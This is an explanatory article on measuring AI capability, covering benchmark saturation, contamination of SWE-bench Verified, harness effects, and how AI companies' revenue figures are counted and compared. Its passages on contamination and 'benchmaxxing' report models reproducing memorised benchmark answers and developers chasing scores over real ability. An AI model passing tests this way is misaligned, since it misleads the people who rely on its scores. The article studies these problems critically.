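# Revenue and private tests as measures of AI capability

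## Why look beyond public benchmarks?

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models, consisting of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress, and companies publish the scores when they launch a product. The results can redirect the whole field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the deep learning boom began in 2012, when a neural network beat rival methods by a wide margin on an image-recognition benchmark called ImageNet.

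By late 2026 the leading models scored close to full marks on several of the best-known benchmarks, and some scores partly reflected answers that the models had seen in training. AI companies and outside observers now rely more on revenue from the models and on internal task suites as evidence of capability. An internal task suite is a set of tasks that a company keeps private and uses to score models.

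### What a score records

A model's capability is what it can do on a stated kind of task, with stated tools, time and computing budget. "Good at mathematics" is too vague to describe a capability, but "solves research-level problems with a Python tool and at most a million tokens" is specific enough. A token is a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. The Python tool and token limit come from *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the rules page for a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

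*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. In GSM8K, an older test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school-level word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the key. A benchmark counts as public if its tasks, or at least its rules and scoring, are open, so that several parties can run it. FrontierMath qualifies even though Epoch AI keeps nearly all of its problems secret.

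A model's benchmark score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model its prompts and tools, runs it and collects its answers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports how OpenAI's new model did on puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 98.6% at the same effort setting with a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

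The effort setting controls how much computation a model spends on a task before it answers. In the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. The maximum setting also cost less, about $26,000 for the test compared with $48,000 at medium, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. In the more favourable harness, the same change made almost no difference. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9%, which matches the best run in that harness. A reader who sees only that figure cannot tell how much it depends on the set-up.

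Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers. With 29 expert reviewers, Bean and colleagues examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Even the 53.4% is generous, since it includes articles that only pointed to the realism of their tasks. By a stricter standard, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) says that "few, if any" benchmarks have been properly validated.

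Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts some other outcome. A commonsense quiz has it, for instance, if models that score higher also do better on practical tasks that need common sense. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) treats that link as largely unexamined. People who build benchmarks disagree about how much to expect from high scores. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski discussed GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. He said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would master such questions, he would have predicted far larger economic effects than those that followed. His colleague Greg Burnham replied that models with high GPQA scores really can answer self-contained expert questions, and that people had read more into the scores than the test measured. Both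 can be right, because GPQA measured a real ability that was a smaller part of scientific work than many people assumed.

### Saturation: FrontierMath Tier 4

A test is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 12* of a course on training language models that once scores are near the maximum, models miss only the hardest and the mislabelled questions, so most tests level off at 90–95%. He advises treating a gap of about one point between the scores in two companies' press releases as noise.

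Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 because older mathematics tests no longer distinguished between the best models. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for it. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each contributor spent weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a question that a computer could mark. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

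The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at launch was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports the later results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after its launch.

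The early and late scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Faulty answer keys may well have lowered the earlier scores, but they cannot explain most of the rise. Even if the best model at launch had solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored only about a third.

Two of the 43 problems are public, so Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of the remaining 41, and Fable 5's 90.2% means it solved 37. A three-problem gap is weak evidence that Astra is more capable, and a better model could solve at most one more problem than Astra did. Harder tests exist. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. That test leaves plenty of room for improvement, but for now it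 separates most models no better than the saturated one does.

### Contamination: SWE-bench Verified

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes tasks or answers from a test. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the simplest case, in which the model reproduces a solution instead of deriving one. The best-documented example involves SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of programming ability.

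SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the fix. It must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after experienced engineers had screened 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

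Progress had slowed. The best score had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test accounted for the remaining failures. It audited 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found material flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that the description never mentioned. One test imports a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.
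- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features that the description left out.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies to a subset chosen for its difficulty, and the rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower. Still, that share of the subset is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model with no inside knowledge should therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best models were already near 81%.

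Some models had seen parts of the benchmark before they were tested. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that was not in the task description, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. This kind of probing proves that a model has seen some of the answers, but it can't be used to calculate what the model would have scored without them.

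OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within the year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The company reported that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, a model that passes 80% must be passing some of the broken tasks, and OpenAI did find tasks whose tests were too lax to catch an incomplete fix.

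### The two substitutes

Revenue can indicate AI capability because buyers spend their own money, can often inspect the work they get, and can switch to a competitor. Unlike public benchmarks, revenue has no answers for a model to memorise and no maximum score. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, call the sales of OpenAI and Anthropic "a real-world handle on the usefulness of today's AI". They estimate that customers were paying the two companies almost ten billion dollars a month by August 2026. The main complication, they concede, is that revenue rises both when models improve and when more people adopt existing ones.

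Supporters of internal task suites point to the problem with SWE-bench Verified. Tasks that never appear on the internet cannot enter training data from there, and a company can draw them from the work its customers do. Naman Jain makes this case in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* for CursorBench, which the maker of a popular programming tool built from its own engineers' sessions. He argues that it separates models better than public benchmarks do and agrees more closely with the results developers get. OpenAI likewise concluded from its audit that the field needs more privately written tests, despite the expense.

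Keeping a test secret protects it less than it seems to. Burnham pointed out on Epoch AI's podcast that a developer might happen to buy training material that closely resembles a hidden test. The model would then have trained on similar material even though nobody leaked the test. When the owner of a private test suite also trains the models, outsiders have to trust it to keep the tests out of training.

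### Who relies on these measures

Buyers want to know how much useful work they get for a dollar. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) lists questions for them to ask, including how often the AI gets the work right and whether spending yields more as usage grows. The article also notes that this approach suits OpenAI, because the company can more easily justify an expensive model if customers judge it by the work completed.

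Investors look for the companies that will keep the profits. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion* says that firms such as Sequoia read the revenue figures as proof that most of the value lies with the companies that make the models. This claim concerns market position, and a company can hold a strong position without having the most capable model.

Forecasters want a measure they can extrapolate. The forum post *Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously* favors revenue over benchmark scores for predicting when artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive. It argues that revenue tracks real-world effects more directly, and that nobody knows which benchmark score would correspond to such a system.

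Safety teams need to know whether a model can do something dangerous and whether it needs more safeguards before release. OpenAI uses capability tests to decide this under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. An error here is more serious than a poor purchase, and revenue is little help because a model may have a dangerous ability that no customer pays for. Regulators face the same questions, usually with less access to the evidence.

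### Four tests for a measure

These groups can put the same four questions to a revenue figure, an internal score or a public benchmark.

1. Does it track capability? The number should rise when models can do more, and should stay put when only the price, the marketing or the harness has changed.
2. Can it be gamed? Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses the word "benchmaxxing" for developers who chase high scores while their models lag in the abilities behind them. Revenue has its own version, since a company can buy growth with discounts.
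3. Can it compare companies? Two sales figures need the same accounting rules, and two test scores need the same tasks, harness and budget.
4. Can an outsider check it? SWE-bench Verified did well on this one. Its problems and tests were open, so any competent engineer could confirm that a correct fix fails for want of a function called `get_annotation`. The same openness helped to put the answers into training data.

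## What does an AI company's revenue measure?

Revenue is the money that a company earns from sales, before it subtracts any costs. News reports about AI companies also quote profits, losses, spending commitments and projected yearly sales, and readers can easily mistake one for another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published all of these in November 2026, in the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, give the main figures:

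| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue | $17.0 billion | Sales from July to September 2026 |
| Run-rate revenue | $81 billion | Sales in the weeks before October 31, multiplied up to a year |
| Operating loss | $567 million | July–September revenue minus the costs of running the business |
| Net loss | $23.3 billion | The operating loss plus other items, mainly a change in the value of debts |
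| Commitments | $895.4 billion | Future spending under signed contracts, nearly all for computing |

### Recognised revenue and run-rate revenue

Recognised revenue is sales counted in a past period under accounting rules. A company counts a sale as it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer pays. If someone buys a $240 yearly subscription on July 1, the seller recognises $60 by the end of September and the other $180 over the next nine months. Anthropic had recognised revenue of $16,956 million in the third quarter, according to not-yet-audited accounts cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

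Run-rate revenue is the sales of a recent short period multiplied up to a year. Ehsan gives Anthropic's formula:

run-rate revenue = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, so a company with $5 billion in usage fees over 28 days and $1 billion a month in subscriptions would have a run rate of $65 billion plus $12 billion, or $77 billion. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews column that gave the same formula in May, so Anthropic's figures from spring and autumn are probably comparable.

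Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four gives about $68 billion, well short of the $81 billion run rate. The quarterly figure averages sales from July to September, while the run rate depends mostly on October, when sales were higher. For a fast-growing company the run rate is more up to date, but anything unusual in those four weeks has a large effect on it. Axios mentions an executive whose company accidentally ran up a Claude bill of half a billion dollars in one month. Usage fees of that size within the 28 days would add $6.5 billion to the run rate.

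Anthropic warns that the number is not a forecast, that nobody outside the company has verified it, and that holidays can affect it. It also warns that the number can include fees from customers it later finds to have broken its usage policies.

### Profits, losses and commitments

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but in the third its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue. The company's explanation, which Rijo quotes, has two main parts. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Customers get the same answers from Claude whichever kind of contract supplies the computers,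 so a swing from profit to loss is poor evidence of a change in capability.

The net loss is even less informative. About $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion was a non-cash charge on convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, the company owes the lender more, and it may have to record the increase as a loss even though it has paid no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the same explanation for a loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year. A breakthrough in the company's models could therefore increase its net loss, because investors would pay more for the shares.

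Spending commitments are contracts to spend money in the future, and Anthropic has to spend $70 billion of the $895.4 billion within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total had reached $900.9 billion by November 10, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the part that falls before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. These totals leave out another $150–175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

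At the third quarter's pace, the $895.4 billion in contracts equals about 13 years of revenue. Contracts on that scale are evidence that a company expects demand to grow enormously, perhaps because it expects much better models. The customers have made no matching promise, and Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time.

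### Sales through cloud partners

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps part of the payment. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20. Under gross counting, the AI company records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses. Under net counting, it records $80 of revenue. The profit is the same, but revenue is 25% higher under gross counting.

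Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts such sales gross, while OpenAI counts some of its partner sales net. The choice depends on whether the AI company is the "principal", which controls the service and is responsible for delivering it to the customer, or only an agent in someone else's sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can end up using different methods, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic kept its gross method in the October prospectus.

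A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net counting would lower its revenue by about 6–10%. At the time, Anthropic reported annualised revenue of over $65 billion and OpenAI about $40 billion. Net counting would shrink the gap from about $25 billion to between $19 billion and $21 billion, leaving Anthropic well ahead. If the two companies' revenues were within a few percent of each other, the accounting method alone could determine which company appeared larger.

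### How Epoch AI estimates private companies' revenue

Privately held companies rarely publish their accounts. Epoch AI has estimated the half-yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for 2023 and 2024. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it fitted exponential growth curves to figures from media reports, then added up the monthly values on each curve. The reports mostly trace back to investor materials or company leaders.

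Epoch AI found only four reported monthly revenue figures for Anthropic. The first was $100 million in October 2023 and the second was $875 million in January 2025, both annualised. Midway between those dates, an exponential curve through the two points gives about $296 million, while a straight line gives $488 million. The estimated total for 2024 therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of growth.

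Epoch AI allows for this by running the calculation 1,000 times. Each run varies the reported amounts (by up to about 30% either way in most runs) and their dates (by about two weeks), and fills the long gap in Anthropic's record with a different path. The spread of the results gives the error range.

Google DeepMind's published revenue is payment from other parts of Google for research, so Epoch AI used another method to estimate its sales. It compared visits to Gemini's website, app downloads and monthly users with the same measures for ChatGPT and Claude. It estimated sales to programmers the same way, from visits to developer documentation. It assumed that each visit or user brought in roughly as much money as at the rival companies, but allowed for an error of up to a factor of five in either direction. Its results for OpenAI and Anthropic were within 15% of other public estimates. Its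 results for Google DeepMind differed from other estimates by 48% to 85%, although those estimates may have counted different things.

Epoch AI counts only what outside customers pay for a company's own models. This excludes Microsoft's revenue from reselling OpenAI's models and any money Google makes by using Gemini to improve its search engine, which may be far more than Google's direct sales. Meta gave its Llama models away and earned little from them directly. A company can have a very capable model and almost no direct revenue from it if it uses the model inside other products or lets people download it for free.

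### Customers, usage and price

Revenue is the sum, over all of a company's products, of customers times usage times price:

R = Σᵢ (Nᵢ × Uᵢ × Pᵢ)

For product i, N is the number of customers, U is the average amount each one uses, and P is the average price per unit. For models sold by the token, U might be millions of tokens a month. For a flat subscription, U is one subscription per customer, however much the customer uses it.

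Suppose a company sells one product to 1,000 customers, who each use 10 million tokens a month at $10 per million. Its monthly revenue is 1,000 × 10 × $10 = $100,000. Usage then rises fivefold, to 50 million tokens per customer, and the price falls by 60%, to $4 per million. Revenue doubles to 1,000 × 50 × $4 = $200,000, though the model hasn't changed. Customers may have found new uses for it, or the lower price may have made old uses worthwhile. If usage had only doubled, revenue would have fallen by 20%.

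Anthropic's filing contains an example of the price term. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so without the cuts the same usage would have brought an increase of about $6 billion. Since some of the cuts came with new versions, a customer could have received a better model while paying less per token. The improvement would then have increased revenue only if usage rose enough to make up for the lower price.

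The customer and usage terms are harder to separate from outside the company. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and that about 250 of them had brought in more than $10 million. Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a group of existing customers now pays about nine times what the same customers paid in an earlier period, usually a year before. Much of Anthropic's growth therefore came from existing customers. They may have found the newer models more useful, or they may have given more of their employees access.

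### Price depends on the next-best option

The price term has a further complication. Suppose a task done by model A is worth $100 to a buyer. A rival, model B, does a slightly worse job that is worth $90, and it costs $5. The buyer would gain $85 by choosing B. To win the sale, A has to leave the buyer with at least as much, so it can charge at most $15. In general:

highest price for A = price of B + (value of A − value of B)

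Now suppose B catches up, so that its work is also worth $100, and it still costs $5. A can then charge at most $5. Its price has fallen by two-thirds, although A has not changed and would score the same as before on a test of the same task. The price can also stay the same when the models improve. If B does not catch up, and instead both models improve so that each one's work is worth $50 more, A can still charge only $15.

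Price therefore reflects the size of a model's lead. The example assumes that buyers know what each model is worth to them and can switch freely, but often they can't switch freely. If moving to B would cost the buyer $10 in new software and training, A can charge up to $10 more, and its revenue then partly measures the cost of switching.

The size of the lead also varies by task. Executives told Axios that they increasingly send everyday work to the cheapest model that can do it and keep the leading models for the hardest jobs. In the formula, A and B are worth the same on everyday work, so A cannot charge extra for it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes the complaint that some freely available models are "as good without the price tag".

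Mowshowitz thinks a shrinking lead contributed to Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. He writes that users disliked several of its Claude Opus models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions seasonal effects and problems with data retention. This is one commentator's reading, and the filing's totals cannot show how much each cause mattered. But his account fits the example, in which a company loses sales because a rival has improved.

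### What else moves revenue

Distribution affects revenue because businesses tend to buy from suppliers they already use. Amazon sells Claude to its cloud customers through its Bedrock service, so a company with an Amazon account can start using the model without finding a new supplier. A competitor with an equally good model but no such partner would probably sell less. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which resell its models, at $269 billion or more.

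Computing supply limits an AI company's sales. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in a statement: "At times, capacity leads usage. At other times, usage leads capacity" (quoted in Peters, 2026, *OpenAI's 2026 'focus' is 'practical adoption'*). When usage leads capacity, the company has more demand than it can serve, so its revenue will jump when a new data centre opens, even if the model stays the same.

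A company with plenty of investors' money can subsidize its prices, selling below cost to attract customers, and the extra sales count as revenue. Ehsan describes a related loop, in which Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, invest in Anthropic and get some of the money back when it buys their cloud services. These purchases directly raise the cloud providers' sales, but the investments raise Anthropic's revenue only indirectly, by helping to pay for the computers that serve its customers.

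Trust and regulation can override quality. A bank or hospital may turn down the best model if the supplier stores the data that staff send, which is why data retention is on Mowshowitz's list. A government can bar a model from public contracts or from a whole country. In either case, customers may buy a weaker model that meets their legal requirements. The seller loses revenue even though its model is just as capable as before.

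### What the customer gains

A seller's revenue is what its customers pay, which can be very different from what they gain. In the example above, the buyer first pays A $15 for work worth $100 and so gains $85, which economists call consumer surplus. After B catches up, the buyer pays $5, so the seller's revenue falls by $10 and consumer surplus rises by $10 to $95.

Nobody knows how much of the value AI creates for its users becomes revenue for AI companies. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI made a rough estimate of how much OpenAI might earn from near-term products. He supposed that AI could make people 10% more productive at all work they can do remotely, which he took to be about 20% of a $110 trillion world economy. That comes to $2.2 trillion of extra value a year, and OpenAI would earn $220 billion if it captured 10% of it. Burnham calls the numbers speculative, and notes that estimates of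 the productivity effect vary widely and include negative ones. He also cites an estimate that puts the consumer surplus from AI at about ten times revenue. If competition cut OpenAI's share from 10% to 5%, its revenue would halve even if AI remained just as useful.

Customers can also pay for something that doesn't benefit them, as with the accidental half-billion-dollar bill. In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (July 17, 2026), Friar proposes that customers measure the benefit directly, as "Useful Intelligence per Dollar". The buyers' questions about reliability and growing usage mentioned earlier come from this proposal, in which Friar also asks whether the AI completes work that matters and what each successful task costs.

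The question about cost comes with an explicit calculation:

cost per successful task = full cost of the work ÷ number of tasks that met the quality bar

The full cost of using an AI model includes its fees, employees' time, human review, failed attempts and corrections. Suppose a firm gives 100 tasks to each of two models and pays an employee $5 to check each result. The cheap model costs $1 a task and gets 60 right, so the firm pays $600, or $10 per success. The expensive model costs $3 a task and gets 90 right, so the firm pays $800, or about $8.90 per success, which makes it the better buy. If checking costs only $1 per result, the cheap model is the better buy, at about $3.30 per success compared with $4.40 for the expensive one.

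This formula is closer than revenue to what a customer wants to know, and it rewards reliability. But it shares some of revenue's weaknesses as a measure of capability. A price cut or a cheaper way of checking the work improves the result even if the model stays the same. Friar advises each business to define "done" for itself, which suits that business but makes its results hard to compare with others'. The formula also counts every successful task equally, so the customer still has to decide separately how much the work is worth.

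Friar's own evidence for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol comes largely from benchmarks. On DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, Sol scored 72.7% against 69.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost an estimated 36.2% less. The cost estimate covers only the fees for using the models, not the review, corrections and staff time that she tells customers to count.

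## Does revenue rise with capability, and can it forecast advanced AI?

Price cuts, new data centres and rivals' launches all affect an AI company's revenue. Over several years, those effects might average out and leave a trend that follows capability. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd treats revenue this way and calls it his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. He reasons that a company that pays more for AI is probably getting more useful work from it. Todd accepts that price can differ from value, but he expects strong competition from freely available models to keep price below value.

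### Combined revenue and the public index

Todd added up the revenue of the companies with the most advanced models, leaving out Google because its Gemini sales are hard to separate from the rest of its business. The table lists his growth figures alongside the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI fits to many benchmark results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The ECI gains come from Epoch AI's list of scores, which runs to December 2025.

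| Period | Combined revenue growth | Best ECI score, start to end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.2 times | 125.8 to 142.3 | 16.5 points |
| 2025 | 4.7 times | 142.3 to 154.0 | 11.7 points |
| Early 2026 | 8 times, annualised | – | – |

Revenue grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, but the best ECI score rose less. The early scores are uncertain (the range for GPT-4, the best model at the end of 2023, is 114.6 to 132.7), so the smaller gain in 2025 may be noise, but the index still shows no speed-up like the one in revenue. For early 2026, Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Anthropic's Mythos model. He thinks this estimate is slightly too high and that Mythos was roughly on the existing trend.

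The index did speed up earlier. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. It also finds that the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

Revenue may have followed capability with a delay. Companies need time to try a new model, build it into their products and train their staff, so a jump in capability in 2024 could well have raised spending in 2025 and 2026. In exponential terms, growth of 4.7 times a year is 33% faster than growth of 3.2 times (ln 4.7 ÷ ln 3.2 ≈ 1.33), close to METR's 40%.

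Todd's simpler explanation is that total growth sped up because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, made up a rising share of revenue. OpenAI had been growing 3–4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. If one company starts with $9 billion of revenue and triples it every year, while another starts with $1 billion and multiplies it by ten, their combined revenue goes from $10 billion to $37 billion, then $181 billion, then $1,243 billion. The total grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 times in the second and 6.9 times in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd's own figures follow a similar pattern, so they are weak evidence that AI as a whole was improving faster.

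It is also unclear how general the improvement was. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several trend lines for each of four measures. The ECI, the METR time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best explanation was a faster trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth measure, a set of programming puzzles called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up that developers have not trained them for.

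The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that models may not have improved as quickly at other kinds of work. A law firm and a software company could therefore see very different gains from the same new model, and their spending would probably differ too.

### Anthropic's fast quarter and slow quarter

Anthropic's quarterly accounts allow a closer comparison. To convert a quarter's growth to a yearly rate, add it to one and raise the result to the fourth power:

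yearly growth factor = (1 + quarterly growth)⁴

Growth of 144% means revenue multiplied by 2.44 in the quarter. Four such quarters in a row would multiply it by about 36. The table applies the formula to revenue figures from Nolan, Fortune (2026) and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth per quarter | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
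| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | – | – |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | 9.5 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 85% (average of two quarters) | 12 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 36 |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 4.6 |

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the yearly growth factor of Anthropic's revenue fell from 36 to 4.6, which is a 57% drop in the exponential growth rate. If revenue tracked capability closely, Anthropic's models should have been improving at less than half their earlier pace.

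No known capability measure slowed like that. METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress continued elsewhere too, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solving nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 in September.

However, capability measures are too coarse to show whether revenue rises with capability from quarter to quarter. A company releases only a few major models a year, so its best score rises in steps. The uncertainty in a single ECI score can also be large. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4.5 is six points wide, about half the gain in the best score during 2025.

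The slow quarter looks less dramatic when combined with the fast one. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, equivalent to growing 81 times in a year. Over the two quarters together, revenue grew 3.6 times, equivalent to about 13 times a year, which is close to the company's longer trend. Much of the first-quarter surge would appear only in the second quarter's recognised revenue.

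Growth has slowed further in the most recent figures. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a market-research firm, puts the company's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $65 billion in July 2026 and $80 billion at the end of October. The last increase, over about three months, is equivalent to growing by a factor of about 2.3 per year. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus not to extrapolate from its earlier growth: "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates".

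Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Adding back the $600 million that Anthropic lost to cheaper new versions and discounts raises third-quarter growth from 47% to 52%, and the annualized growth factor from 4.6 to 5.3.

A shortage of computing power probably explains more. Todd wrote that growth of 81 times a year could not last because there were too few chips to serve customers. He also noted that the cost of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the shortage, Parekh quotes a report that Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. A shortage would also explain why Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter. It explains the discounts less well, because a company that can't serve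 all its customers has little reason to lower prices, unless the new versions are cheaper to run.

Todd had said that the crucial question was whether Anthropic, once it earned most of the revenue, would keep growing about tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's rate because there was no more market share to take. The third quarter's rate of 4.6 is closer to OpenAI's 3–4, which is consistent with a slowdown, though it is only one quarter.

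### Companies compared at one date

Revenue growth over time reflects both better models and wider adoption. Comparing several companies at one date partly separates the two, since they all sell into the same market.

At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI score at 154.0, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0. Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 149.9. The error ranges overlap, so the order is uncertain, but Anthropic clearly had no large lead. In the following months, its revenue pulled far ahead. OpenAI's sales rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. That is growth of 18%, or 1.9 times a year. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the same quarter.

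The new models Anthropic released in those months may have been especially good at the work that customers pay for. Todd reports that on the company's private version of the ECI, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. His best guess is that the private index includes more programming and more agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with tools. If so, revenue may have followed one commercially important ability, while the public index followed a broader average that includes difficult mathematics.

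Revenue tracks capability less closely between companies of different sizes. Epoch AI scores Mistral's Large 2 at 128.3 and the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 129.8, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Yet in its revenue study, Epoch AI cites annualised revenue of about $40 million for Mistral in November 2024 and $4 billion for OpenAI that September. OpenAI did have a stronger model by then, o1-preview, which scored 135.2, but a lead of about seven points over Large 2 can hardly explain a hundredfold difference in revenue. ChatGPT's fame and its much larger number of users are more likely causes.

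### Chinese models that earn nothing from their users

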